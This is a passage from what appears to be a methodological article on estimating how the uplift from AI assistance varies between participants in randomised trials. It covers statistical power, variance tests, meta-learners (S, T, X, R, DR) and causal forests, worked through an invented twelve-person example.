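Only nine people completed all three. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the control arm, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from the control arm's 6.6% to about 12%. The forecasts implied that AI would multiply the odds by 2.9, which is close to a tripling, so power fell from 90% to 73% mostly because successes were rare, not because the target effect was different.

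The formula for the standard error of an odds ratio, on the logarithmic scale, shows why rarity matters so much:

standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of successes in the two arms, and c and d are the numbers of failures. The smallest counts contribute most to the sum. The core tasks had 4 and 5 successes and 73 and 71 failures, which give a standard error of 0.69. Cell culture had 53 and 42 successes and 24 and 34 failures, which give 0.34. Precision depends on the square of the standard error, so the 153 people provided about as much information on the core tasks as 36 would have on cell culture. Adding more people who fail barely reduces the standard error. The same problem arises when almost everybody succeeds, because failures are then the small counts.

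Splitting nine successes between two groups leaves two or three in each combination of group and arm. The standard error of the interaction is then about 1.4, so its 95% interval extends from one fifteenth of the estimate to fifteen times the estimate. (This formula is itself unreliable with such small counts, but no better formula could supply the missing information.)

Percentage points can make a rare outcome look easier to study than it is. Because s is smaller when success is rare, the smallest detectable difference is about 21 points on the core tasks, compared with 44 for cell culture. But 21 points is more than three times the control arm's success rate on the core tasks. More realistically, AI might double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% in half the participants and do nothing for the other half. We calculate that detecting this would take about 2,200 people.

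### Can a trial show that uplift varies without saying for whom?

Some tests detect only whether uplift differs between people, which seems less demanding than finding out who gains most. The usual idea is that if AI adds the same amount to everyone's score, the spread of scores stays the same. A different spread in the AI arm is therefore evidence that uplift varies.

Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, tried ten such tests on simulated trials. They gave each person an uplift that depended on the person's score without treatment, so that the variance of scores in the treated arm was 1, 1.56 ("moderate" variation) or 2.25 ("large" variation) times the variance in the control arm. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of settings and counted how often each test found that uplift varied.

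The table gives their results for a test that compares the ratio of the two variances with the ratios produced by repeatedly shuffling people between the arms.

| Distribution of scores | Variation in uplift | 25 people per arm | 50 per arm | 250 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Moderate | 17% | 33% | 94% |
| Bell curve | Large | 43% | 78% | 100% |
| More extreme scores | Moderate | 12% | 19% | 63% |
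| More extreme scores | Large | 30% | 52% | 96% |
| Strongly skewed | Moderate | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Strongly skewed | Large | 14% | 20% | 44% |

A test with no power would still give a positive result about 5% of the time, so the results for skewed scores with moderate variation are barely better than guessing at the smaller sample sizes. This problem affects AI trials that measure time, where scores are usually skewed because a few people take far longer than the rest. Some other tests looked more powerful on skewed scores but were unreliable. Two that assume a bell curve gave false positives in 52% to 66% of the skewed trials in which everyone had the same uplift.

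Anand and Idan randomly divided the novices in their AI arm among four sets of study instructions, and report that one of these, a map of the concepts to learn, reduced the variation in exam scores. If about half of the 179 participants were in the AI arm, each set of instructions had at most about 22 people, which is close to the smallest group size in the table. With 25 people per group, the variance test misses even a 2.25-fold difference more than half the time.

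Equal spreads also do not show that everyone gains the same amount. Suppose that individual uplift has a standard deviation half as large as that of scores without AI, and a correlation of −0.25 with those scores. The variation in uplift then adds exactly as much variance as the larger gains of weaker performers remove, so both arms have the same variance. If scores and uplift follow bell curves, the distribution of scores also has the same shape in both arms, so none of these tests could detect the variation in uplift even with unlimited participants. The tests also cannot detect it when the outcome is success or failure on a single task, because the success rate alone determines the variance.

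Nestler and Salditt therefore advise researchers to think about likely moderators before the trial and measure them. In a further simulation with a known moderator and a sample size of 100, an ordinary interaction test detected the variation 93% of the time, compared with about 18% for the two variance tests. But the simulated interaction, which they call moderate, was very strong. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in results. This corresponds to a difference in uplift of about 1.5 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups, nearly four times the difference between the education groups in Argentina.

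## How do the T-learner and X-learner estimate uplift for each kind of participant?

An interaction test requires researchers to name a characteristic in advance and specify how uplift depends on it, usually as a gap between two groups or a straight line. Hong and colleagues tested three characteristics this way, one at a time. But uplift may depend on a combination of characteristics. Anand and Idan, for example, found the largest gains among students who knew little about the subject and were good at using AI. Ten yes/no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, and most trials have fewer participants than that, so researchers can't test each combination separately.

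Meta-learners estimate tau(x) for all combinations of characteristics at once, without anyone having to specify which characteristics matter. They use base learners, which are ordinary prediction methods such as linear regression, to fill in estimates for rare combinations from similar participants. Künzel and colleagues described the general framework, named two older methods the S-learner and T-learner, and added their own, the X-learner. According to Okasa (2022), in *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects*, the older two come partly from marketing, where analysts had proposed early versions for uplift modelling by 2002. None of the three can add information that a trial did not collect, so the sample sizes in the previous section still apply.

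All three start from two functions, the mean score without AI and the mean score with it, among people with characteristics x:

mu0(x) = E[Y(0) | X = x]

mu1(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x]

tau(x) = mu1(x) − mu0(x)

Below, m0(x) and m1(x) stand for a base learner's estimates of the two functions.

An invented trial of twelve people shows how the T-learner and X-learner differ. The only characteristic is skill, which is measured before the trial as level 1, 2 or 3. Each arm has two people at each level.

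| Skill level | Control scores | Control mean | AI scores | AI mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38, 42 | 40 | 50, 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 50, 60 | 55 | 55, 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 45, 55 | 50 | 64, 74 | 69 |

Suppose the true uplift is 12 points for everyone. The researchers don't know this, but a good method should give them estimates close to 12 points.

### The S-learner: one model for both arms

The S stands for "single". The analyst fits one model, m(x, w), to all participants, with the arm (w = 1 for AI, 0 for control) as just another column in the data beside skill, age and the rest. The model then predicts each person's score twice, once with the arm set to AI and once with it set to control, and the difference is the estimated uplift:

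S(x) = m(x, 1) − m(x, 0)

The weakness of this method is that the model can ignore which arm a participant was in. A regression tree, for example, divides participants by yes/no questions and predicts the mean score of each resulting group. At each step it chooses the question that most reduces the squared errors of its predictions, so it may never divide participants by arm.

A tree limited to one split can divide the twelve people in three ways. Splitting by arm reduces the sum of squared errors by 507, compared with 323 for separating level 1 from the rest and 131 for separating level 3 from the rest, so the tree splits by arm. It predicts 61.3 with AI and 48.3 without, so the S-learner estimates an uplift of 13 for everyone, which is very close to the truth.

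Now suppose that everyone at level 3 had scored 20 points more, with or without AI. Uplift is unchanged, but separating level 3 from the rest now reduces the squared errors by 1,944, compared with 507 for dividing people by arm. The tree therefore splits by skill and not by arm, and the S-learner estimates zero uplift for everyone. If the tree can make a second split, it divides the level 3 participants by arm. The S-learner then estimates an uplift of 19 at level 3 and zero at levels 1 and 2, although no such large difference exists.

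Larger models with more data can fail in the same way. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment, with a final sample of 501 people, in which canvassers held ten-minute doorstep conversations to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The conversations raised tolerance by 0.22 points on the researchers' scale, about three times the standard error. But characteristics measured beforehand, including people's earlier attitudes, accounted for 77% of the variation in tolerance in the control arm. They predicted tolerance so much better than the arm did that the S-learner, which used a random forest (an average of many trees), rarely split on the arm. Almost none of its estimates of individual uplift differed significantly from zero, even though the average effect was clear.

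In AI trials, earlier performance usually predicts scores well, and the average uplift may be modest by comparison. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that many machine learning methods will probably shrink the effect to zero in such settings. The same tendency makes the S-learner hard to beat when AI has no effect. As partial remedies, Okasa tests a forest in which the arm is always a candidate for the next split, and Künzel and colleagues suggest shrinking estimates towards the average effect instead of towards zero. The latter seems the better default for an AI trial with a clear average uplift, since it is then more sensible to start by assuming that everyone gains about the same than that nobody gains.

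### The T-learner: one model for each arm

The T-learner ("two") makes it impossible to ignore the arm. The analyst fits m0 to the control arm alone and m1 to the AI arm alone, then subtracts:

T(x) = m1(x) − m0(x)

In the twelve-person trial, the simplest base learner is the mean score at each skill level:

level 1: 55 − 40 = 15

level 2: 60 − 55 = 5

level 3: 69 − 50 = 19

Beginners, people in the middle and experts all gain 12 points from AI. But an analyst might report that AI helps beginners and experts and does little for people in the middle, and could easily think of a reason, perhaps that people in the middle trust their own judgment too much to take advice.

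To see where the differences come from, suppose the true mean scores are 43, 50 and 55 without AI, and therefore 55, 62 and 67 with it. The table compares these with the trial means.

| Skill level | Control mean minus true mean | AI mean minus true mean | T-learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 12 + 0 + 3 = 15 |
| 2 | +5 | −2 | 12 − 2 − 5 = 5 |
| 3 | −5 | +2 | 12 + 2 + 5 = 19 |

At level 2, two people in the control arm happened to do well, which made AI look almost useless, while at level 3 two happened to do badly, which made it look very useful. The T-learner treats these chance results as part of each arm's pattern, so subtracting one arm's predictions from the other's turns unrelated luck into a difference in uplift. Scores in this trial have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points among people at the same level in the same arm. With two people in each mean, the estimated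 uplift at one level also has a standard error of 6.6 points. The 14-point gap between levels 2 and 3 is only 1.5 times its own standard error of 9.3.

More sophisticated base learners reduce this noise by preferring simple patterns, but they can introduce a different error. The lasso, for instance, is a linear regression with a penalty that pulls its coefficients towards zero. Suppose each level of skill adds 10 points in both arms, but the lasso shrinks this to 9 in the AI arm and 6 in the control arm. Uplift then appears to rise by 3 points per level. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) warns that two separate lassos can push the estimated uplift away from zero in this way even if the true uplift is zero for everyone. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) describes the same problem for other models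 that simplify each arm separately. *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023) points out that the problem can be worse when one arm is smaller, because the base learner may smooth that arm more heavily.

The underlying trouble is that the penalty applies to m0 and m1, while the researchers care about the difference between them. Two simple functions can have a complicated difference, and two complicated ones can differ by a constant. (The R-learner, described in the next section, applies the penalty to the difference.)

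Separate models are a good choice when scores with AI follow a different pattern from scores without it. In the Argentine trial, for example, the scores of people who pasted the assistant's text probably depended less on their own writing than scores in the control arm did. Data from one arm then helps little in predicting scores in the other. *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) cautions that methods that share information between the arms can do worse than those that don't, because sharing simplifies the problem only if the effect is small.

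### The X-learner: a model of uplift itself

If researchers could observe each person's uplift, they would not need two models of scores. They could simply fit one model that predicts uplift from the characteristics. The X-learner imitates this by filling in each participant's missing score with a prediction from the other arm, a step that statisticians call imputation. The X refers to the way each arm's data cross over to the other. There are four steps:

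1. Fit m0 to the control arm and m1 to the AI arm, exactly as in the T-learner.
2. Impute an uplift for every participant. For someone in the AI arm it is Y − m0(x), the actual score minus the predicted score without AI. For someone in the control arm it is m1(x) − Y, the predicted score with AI minus the actual score.
3. Fit a model that predicts the imputed uplifts in the AI arm from the characteristics, and call it tau1(x). Do the same in the control arm to get tau0(x).
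4. Average the two models with a weight g(x) between 0 and 1:

X(x) = g(x) × tau0(x) + (1 − g(x)) × tau1(x)

Künzel and colleagues recommend the propensity score for g, which is one half in an evenly split trial.

For the twelve people, the means at each skill level again serve as m0 and m1. The imputed uplifts are:

| Arm | Skill level | Actual scores | Predicted score in the other arm | Imputed uplifts |
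|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 50, 60 | 40 | 10, 20 |
| AI | 2 | 55, 65 | 55 | 0, 10 |
| AI | 3 | 64, 74 | 50 | 14, 24 |
| Control | 1 | 38, 42 | 55 | 17, 13 |
| Control | 2 | 50, 60 | 60 | 10, 0 |
| Control | 3 | 45, 55 | 69 | 24, 14 |

Step 3 needs a base learner for uplift, and it need not be the one used for scores. Here it is a straight line. In the AI arm the six imputed uplifts average 13, which is the height of the line at level 2. Its slope comes from the people at levels 1 and 3:

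slope = [(14 + 24) − (10 + 20)] / 4 = 2

tau1(x) = 13 + 2 × (x − 2)

The control arm's imputed uplifts also average 13, and their slope is [(24 + 14) − (17 + 13)] / 4 = 2, so tau0 is the same line. Averaging two identical lines with a weight of one half changes nothing. The final estimates are:

| Skill level | True uplift | T-learner with level means | X-learner with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
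| 1 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 | 15 |

The average squared error falls from 35.7 to 3.7, but much of that improvement is luck. When the true uplift lies on a line, fitting two numbers (a height and a slope) instead of three separate levels reduces the expected squared error by only a third. The X-learner also still wrongly estimates that people at level 3 gain 4 points more than people at level 1, and the standard error of that difference is 9.3 points, the same as for any T-learner comparison of two levels. If people at level 2 did gain only 5 points, the straight line would not show it.

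Imputed uplifts are meaningful only as averages, because a single one does not measure that person's effect. This is easiest to see when the result is success or failure. In the biology trial, 55.3% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture. If m0 predicts this rate for everyone, a person in the AI arm who succeeded has an imputed uplift of 0.447, and one who failed has −0.553. Neither can be the person's own effect, which must be 1, 0 or −1. The average across the AI arm, where 68.8% succeeded, is 0.135, which matches the 13.5-point difference the trial found.

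The imputed values are also not independent. Both people at level 2 in the AI arm have the same 55 subtracted from their scores, so if the two control participants at that level scored high by luck, both imputed uplifts will be too low. Treating the four imputed uplifts at a level as independent measurements would give a standard error about half the right size.

### When does the X-learner beat the T-learner?

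In the twelve-person trial, the X-learner's improvement came from fitting a straight line, not from crossing over. A T-learner that fits a straight line to each arm predicts 43.3, 48.3 and 53.3 without AI and 54.3, 61.3 and 68.3 with it, so its uplift estimates are 11, 13 and 15, the same as the X-learner's.

Acharki, Lugo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects*, prove more generally that the X-learner gives the same estimates as the T-learner when both stages (the models of scores and the models of uplift) use the same linear regression. Let b0 and b1 be the coefficients that the regression finds in the control arm and the AI arm. In the AI arm, the X-learner subtracts b0's prediction from each score and fits the regression to the differences. Fitting it to the scores alone would give b1, and fitting it to the predictions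 alone would give b0, because they already follow that regression perfectly. Fitting it to the differences therefore gives b1 − b0, which is the T-learner's estimate. The same argument works in the control arm, so it does not matter how g weights the two. If an analyst uses the same linear regression throughout, agreement between the two learners therefore does not confirm the estimate.

With flexible base learners, the T-learner and X-learner no longer give the same estimates, although their estimates may stay close. Acharki and colleagues simulated a randomised trial with 2,000 people and ten versions of the treatment. With random forests, the typical error was 0.041 for the T-learner and 0.037 for the simple version of the X-learner.

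The X-learner's main advantage appears when one arm is much larger than the other. Künzel and colleagues give an example with many control participants and only ten treated ones, all of whom gain exactly 1. The control scores jump at two values of x. There is enough control data to fit those jumps reliably, but fitting anything more complex than a straight line to the ten treated scores would risk overfitting. The T-learner subtracts the fitted control function from that straight line, so its estimate of uplift also jumps, although the true uplift is constant. The X-learner instead subtracts the fitted control function from each of the ten actual scores. This cancels the jumps, so the imputed uplifts cluster around 1 and a simple model fitted to them comes close to the true uplift.

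If 10 of 1,000 participants have AI, the weight g is 0.01, and 99% of the weight goes to tau1, the model fitted to those ten people. The smaller arm gets more weight because tau1 combines its ten real scores with predictions from a model built from 990 people. Tau0 uses 990 real scores, but its predictions come from a model built from only ten people, and errors in that model affect every one of tau0's imputed values.

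Künzel and colleagues confirmed the advantage in a simulation where 1% of people received the treatment. Scores depended on twenty characteristics, but uplift depended on only one. Uplift was 8 when that characteristic was above a threshold and zero when it was below. The X-learner was much more accurate than the other two recipes, whichever base learner they used.

Their theory also shows what an evenly split trial gives up. Let n be the size of the AI arm and m the size of the control arm, and suppose that scores vary smoothly with a single characteristic but follow no particular formula. The squared error of the best general-purpose estimate of such a curve shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), so cutting it to a quarter takes eight times as many people. For a straight line it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and four times as many people are enough. If uplift follows a straight line but scores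 do not, the errors are, leaving out constants:

T-learner: m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/3)

X-learner: m^(−2/3) + 1/n

The X-learner replaces the slow error term for the AI arm with a fast one. It benefits fully only when the control arm is large enough to make the control arm's slow term negligible. With n people in the AI arm, the number of controls, m, must be around n^(3/2), or about 1,000 controls for 100 people with AI. When the arms are equal in size, the control arm's slow term dominates, and the error shrinks no faster than the T-learner's.

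The biology, Argentine and Alibaba trials split participants almost evenly between treatment and control. An X-learner could still help in such trials if scores need a complicated model and uplift a simple one. This is plausible because many things influence how well people perform, and fewer may influence how much AI changes their performance. But it is an assumption, and researchers should not expect gains as large as those in the unbalanced examples. The X-learner would be better suited to a trial in which a company can afford only 20 licences for 500 employees and allocates them by lottery.

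The choice of recipe also matters more in some sample sizes than in others. Künzel and colleagues applied all three to an experiment on 229,461 American voters, a sixth of whom received a letter that used social pressure to get them to vote. The estimates were almost the same, and those of the S-learner and the T-learner had a correlation of 0.99. In simulations that drew smaller samples from the same data, the X-learner did best and the T-learner worst. The 501 people in the canvassing experiment were too few for the recipes to agree. The T-learner's estimates varied most from person to person, the S-learner's barely varied, and the X-learner's fell in between. Künzel and colleagues take the X-learner's result as strong evidence that the conversations changed only some people's views, whereas the original researchers had found no such variation with linear models. The true effects are unknown,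 so the data cannot show which recipe was right, and a researcher who used only one would not have known that the others gave different results.

### Why does the base learner matter?

A meta-learner specifies which models to fit and how to combine them, but the base learner determines what patterns those models can find. In the twelve-person trial, changing the T-learner's base learner from level means to straight lines changed its estimates from 15, 5 and 19 to 11, 13 and 15, as much as switching to the X-learner did.

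Künzel and colleagues compare two base learners, random forests and BART, which both combine many regression trees. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of participants, uses a random subset of characteristics to find each split, and averages the trees' predictions. A prediction for one person therefore depends mostly on the participants the trees group with them, so random forests suit patterns that hold only in some parts of the data.

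BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) adds its trees together instead of averaging them. Each tree is small and explains a little of what the others leave unexplained. Prior assumptions favour trees with few splits and small contributions, so no single tree can dominate. A complicated pattern appears only if the data support it strongly. Because many small trees can add up to something close to a straight line, BART is good at fitting patterns that run through the whole sample. It did very well in a simulation where each arm's scores followed their own linear formula. Random forests did better in another simulation, where scores rose steeply around a threshold in two characteristics.

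BART also provides a measure of uncertainty, because it produces many plausible versions of the whole model, called posterior draws, instead of a single best fit. *Precision Mental Health* (2025) uses these draws to estimate who benefits from treatments for depression, with BART as an S-learner. It fits BART to a trial, copies every participant with the opposite treatment, and predicts both results in every draw. A person's estimated effect is the difference between the two predictions, averaged over the draws, and the spread of that difference gives an interval. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) tested several methods on simulated trials that assign whole groups of people together. BART-based methods had the smallest errors, but even their intervals were sometimes too narrow and missed the true effect more often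 than they should.

As a rule of thumb, Künzel and colleagues recommend the X-learner with BART for small datasets and with random forests for larger ones, unless there is good reason to think the effect is zero for most people. Using BART makes sense for AI trials, which rarely have enough participants to reveal local patterns, but it does not remove the weaknesses of the T-learner and X-learner themselves. In a T-learner, BART limits how much the predicted scores vary within each arm, which restrains the uplift estimates only indirectly. *A Bayesian Additive Regression Tree Model for Learning Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that this indirect restraint is generally too weak when effects are small compared with the other variation in results. This looks true of the biology trial, where effects were modest and people differed widely.

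Using a newer base learner may matter more than the choice of meta-learner. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of simulated datasets, so it can make predictions from a new table of data without further training. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that shares the model's name, compared it with software that automatically selects and tunes a conventional method. In simulations with 500 to 2,000 people, TabPFN had the lower error in 209 of 216 comparisons in which both methods used the same meta-learner. All seven exceptions involved the S-learner in one type of dataset.

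Smaller samples call for more caution. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) used TabPFN to estimate average effects, which is easier than estimating tau(x). With the same 200 simulated people used both to fit the models and to estimate the effect, TabPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 66% of the time, even though the data followed simple formulas. This was apparently because TabPFN memorised who had received the treatment when it estimated the propensity score. A randomised trial can avoid this failure because researchers already know that the propensity score is one half. But all the flexible methods also gave more biased estimates at this sample size, and knowing the propensity score does not make participants' scores easier to predict.

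The settings of a base learner, such as how large each tree may grow, also matter. Künzel and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of settings for the random forests in each recipe, using simulated samples of 1,000 people. Depending on the settings, the X-learner could perform as well as the S-learner when the treatment did nothing, or as well as the T-learner when uplift was complicated, but no combination was best in both situations. In a real trial, researchers don't know which situation applies and can't check their estimates against people's true uplift. If they choose the recipe, base learner and settings after seeing the results, they can therefore make uplift look nearly uniform or highly varied, which is a good reason to register those choices before the trial begins.

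## How do the R-learner and causal forests work?

Unlike the T-learner, the R-learner lets an analyst penalise the uplift estimates directly. Nie and Wager introduced it in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, and the most popular software for causal forests uses the same idea. A causal forest is a random forest whose trees divide participants by differences in uplift rather than in scores.

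### Robinson's equation

The R-learner begins with an equation from a 1988 paper by Peter Robinson. A participant's score is the mean score without AI among similar people, plus the uplift if the participant has AI, plus an error that averages zero:

Y = mu0(x) + W × tau(x) + error

Let e(x) be the propensity score and m(x) the mean score of everyone with characteristics x, whichever arm they are in. A share e(x) of these people have AI, so:

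m(x) = mu0(x) + e(x) × tau(x)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes mu0(x):

Y − m(x) = (W − e(x)) × tau(x) + error

The left side is the outcome residual, which is how far a person scored above or below the mean for similar people. The treatment residual, W − e(x), is +0.5 in the AI arm and −0.5 in the control arm if half of all participants have AI. The equation also holds when the outcome is success or failure.

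Robinson assumed that tau(x) follows a linear formula, as *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) explains, whereas the R-learner can use any model for it. (The R stands for both Robinson and residuals.) The best tau(x) is the one that predicts the outcome residuals with the smallest average squared error, which Nie and Wager call the R-loss:

R-loss = average of [(Y − m(x)) − (W − e(x)) × tau(x)]²

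An analyst applies the method in three steps:

1. Fit a model of scores that ignores the arm, and use it to predict m(x) for every participant. If the propensity score is unknown, fit a model for e(x) too.
2. Subtract the predictions to get the residuals.
3. Find the function tau(x) that minimises the R-loss plus a penalty, which grows as tau(x) becomes more complicated.

Step 1 uses cross-fitting. The analyst typically divides the participants into five or ten groups and predicts the scores in each group with a model trained on the other groups. Without cross-fitting, a flexible model can fit participants' own scores so closely that their residuals shrink towards zero, which also shrinks the estimated uplift.

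### What an evenly split trial simplifies

In a randomised trial the researchers know e(x), so they need no model for it. If the trial is evenly split, the treatment residual is always half a point in one direction or the other, and the R-learner becomes an ordinary regression. Give each participant the value U:

AI arm: U = 2 × (Y − m(x))

control arm: U = 2 × (m(x) − Y)

The R-loss is then a quarter of the average of (U − tau(x))², so step 3 means predicting U from people's characteristics. In an uneven trial, each person's U needs a weight of (W − e(x))². If 10% of participants have AI, a participant in the AI arm has 81 times the weight of one in the control arm. Nie and Wager tested the U-learner, which leaves out these weights, and found it unstable. With an even split the weights are all equal, so the U-learner and the R-learner are the same.

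In the twelve-person trial from the previous section, the mean scores over both arms are 47.5, 57.5 and 59.5 at the three skill levels.

| Skill level | Residuals, AI arm | Residuals, control arm | U, AI arm | U, control arm | Mean of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 12.5 | −9.5, −5.5 | 5, 25 | 19, 11 | 15 |
| 2 | −2.5, 7.5 | −7.5, 2.5 | −5, 15 | 15, −5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5, 14.5 | −14.5, −4.5 | 9, 29 | 29, 9 | 19 |

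The mean of U at each level equals the T-learner's original estimate. A straight line fitted to the twelve values passes through 13 at level 2 and has a slope of 2. Without a penalty, the R-learner therefore estimates 11, 13 and 15 for levels 1, 2 and 3, the same as the X-learner.

Now add a penalty of λ × slope², where λ (lambda) sets its strength. The slope that minimises the total is:

slope = 2/(1 + 6λ)

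With λ = 1/6 the slope is 1 and the estimates are 12, 13 and 14. With λ = 1/2 the estimates are 12.5, 13 and 13.5. As λ grows, all three approach 13, the average uplift in the trial. The penalty helps here because the true uplift is 12 at every level. It would hurt if uplift really rose with skill. A lasso penalty, λ times the absolute value of the slope, makes the slope exactly zero once λ reaches 2/3.

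This penalty can only shrink the difference in uplift between skill levels, unlike the two separate lassos in the previous section. Bayesian causal forests (a different method from the causal forests below) do something similar with BART. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* describes how they use one set of trees for scores and a second, more strongly restrained set for uplift.

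The level means in the table are not cross-fitted, because they include each person's own score. Predicting each person's score from the other three people at the same level would fix this, but it would make every residual a third larger and raise the average estimate from 13 to 17.3. Leaving out someone in the AI arm leaves one AI score and two control scores, so the prediction is too low, and leaving out a control participant makes it too high. Predicting the mean of each arm separately and then averaging the two predictions removes this distortion. The distortion would be only 2% with 50 people at each level, but cross-fitting can distort estimates more when data are scarce. Okasa also found in simulations that using the full sample worked better in small samples.

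### How much do errors in the first step matter?

In an evenly split trial, errors in m(x) largely cancel. If the analyst predicts a mean of 50 at skill level 3 instead of 59.5, the values of U become 28 and 48 in the AI arm and 10 and −10 in the control arm, but their average is still 19. The mistake makes the values noisier without pushing the estimate up or down. The guide to grf, a free software package for causal forests, uses the term "orthogonality" for this robustness to small errors.

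The other learners are less robust than the R-learner. If m0(x) is 3 points too low and m1(x) is 3 points too high, the T-learner overstates uplift by 6 points and the X-learner by 3. The R-learner is unaffected because m(x) is the average of m0(x) and m1(x), so their errors cancel.

Nie and Wager prove that, for one family of base learners, the R-learner's error shrinks as quickly as if the analyst knew m(x) and e(x) exactly. This requires the first-step errors to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of participants. The result describes only how errors fall as samples grow, so it can't be used to work out how large they are with 153 people.

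The analyst can therefore use a flexible model for scores and a simple one for uplift. Nie and Wager tried this on real data from a campaign that phoned voters, adding an artificial effect so that they knew the true uplift. They trained on 100,000 people and predicted turnout with boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small trees. When they then estimated uplift, the average squared error was 0.00047 with a lasso and 0.00123 with boosting.

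Researchers can also use the R-loss to compare models without knowing anyone's true uplift, by calculating it on participants who were not used to fit the model. But most of the loss is variation in outcomes that no model of uplift can explain. In the voter data, the lasso had a cross-validated R-loss of 0.1816 and boosting had one of 0.1818, although one model was more than twice as accurate as the other. In a trial with 153 people, random variation would hide such a small gap.

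In simulations with 500 and 1,000 people, the R-learner stood out when people's characteristics affected both their chance of treatment and their outcomes. This is its greatest strength, but it is of little use in a randomised trial, where treatment is assigned by chance. When treatment was random, all the methods did reasonably well, and the S-, X- and R-learners did best. The T-learner did best when outcomes in the two arms followed unrelated patterns.

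### The doubly robust learner

The doubly robust (DR) learner, which Okasa credits to Kennedy (2020), starts with the T-learner's estimate for each person and corrects it using that person's actual score. In the AI arm, the corrected value is m1(x) − m0(x) + (Y − m1(x))/e(x). In the control arm, it is m1(x) − m0(x) − (Y − m0(x))/(1 − e(x)). The analyst then fits a model to predict these values from people's characteristics. "Doubly robust" means that the values have the right average if either the score models or the propensity score is correct, and in a randomised trial the propensity score is correct by design. For the person at skill level 1 who scored 50 with AI, the value is 15 + 2 × (50 − 55) = 5, which is also that person's U. The two values are always equal when e(x) is one half and m(x) is the average of m0(x) and m1(x), so agreement between the R-learner and the DR-learner in an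 evenly split trial is not evidence that either is right.

### Causal trees

When a regression tree reduces its squared errors as much as possible, it is in effect choosing the two groups whose mean scores differ most, with an allowance for group size. A tree cannot calculate squared errors for uplift, because nobody's uplift is visible, but it can compare the estimated uplift of two groups. Athey and Imbens built causal trees on this principle in 2016. In the version that Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, use to motivate their method, the tree picks the split with the highest value of:

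(n_L × n_R / n²) × (tau_L − tau_R)²

Here n_L and n_R are the numbers of people on the left and right of the split, n is their total, and tau_L and tau_R are the differences between the AI mean and the control mean on each side. The first factor is largest when the two sides have the same number of people, so it discourages splitting off a handful of people.

The twelve-person trial allows two splits:

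| Split | Estimated uplift on each side | Value of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 from levels 2 and 3 | 15 and 12 | 2 |
| Levels 1 and 2 from level 3 | 10 and 19 | 18 |

The causal tree splits off level 3. A regression tree for scores, fitted without the treatment arm, would split off level 1, where scores are lowest. The causal tree ignores this prognostic pattern, as intended, but it estimates an uplift of 10 in one group and 19 in the other, when the true uplift is 12 in both. Because it selects the split with the largest apparent difference in uplift, it tends to select differences that are large by chance.

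Testing every possible split this way is slow, so grf uses a shortcut. It calculates how much each person raises or lowers the group's estimated uplift, then chooses a split as a regression tree would, using those numbers as the outcome. In a group with equal numbers of treated people and controls, each number is twice the person's score minus twice their arm's mean, with the sign reversed for controls. This shortcut also favours splitting off level 3 in the twelve-person trial.

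The splitting rule can go wrong when the arms are unbalanced. *Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) gives an example of six people whom the treatment does not affect. Three always score 0.5 and three always score 1.5. Two of the high scorers are treated but only one of the low scorers is, so the treatment seems to add a third of a point. Separating high scorers from low scorers would correct the error, but the rule gives this split a value of zero because the estimated uplift is then zero on both sides. The rule instead selects a split on another characteristic, which creates a false uplift of 0.5 on one side. Ihlo and Behr are concerned with non-randomised studies, but chance can produce the same imbalance in a small group within a randomised trial.

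If the analyst first subtracts an accurate prediction of each person's score, all six residuals are zero and the false uplift disappears. Athey and colleagues call this subtraction local centring.

### Honesty

In the twelve-person trial, the scores that led the tree to split off level 3 also produced the estimate of 19. Honesty prevents this by using different people to choose the splits and to estimate uplift. The software randomly divides the people available to a tree into two halves and uses one half to choose the splits. It then sorts the other half into the resulting groups, called leaves, and estimates uplift from their scores alone. If level 3 stood out by luck, new people at level 3 would on average show an uplift of 12.

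An honest tree can still split on a useless characteristic. Honesty only stops the tree from exaggerating the difference between the leaves it has chosen. It also halves the data for both jobs, and the grf guide warns that it may hurt performance in very small datasets. The guide suggests using 70% of a tree's data for choosing splits, or turning honesty off. (Later sections consider how honest trees perform in small trials.)

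### One tree in a trial of 153 people

The grf manual, *Generalized Random Forests* (Tibshirani, Athey and colleagues, 2026), lists the default settings. The table shows them applied to a trial the size of the biology trial.

| Setting | Default | In a trial of 153 people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants each tree uses | 0.5 | 76 people |
| Share of those who choose the splits | 0.5 | 38 people, leaving 38 to estimate uplift |
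| Minimum group size | 5 | At least 5 people from each arm on both sides of a split |
| Number of trees | 2,000 | Each person helps choose splits in about 500 trees and estimate uplift in about 500 |

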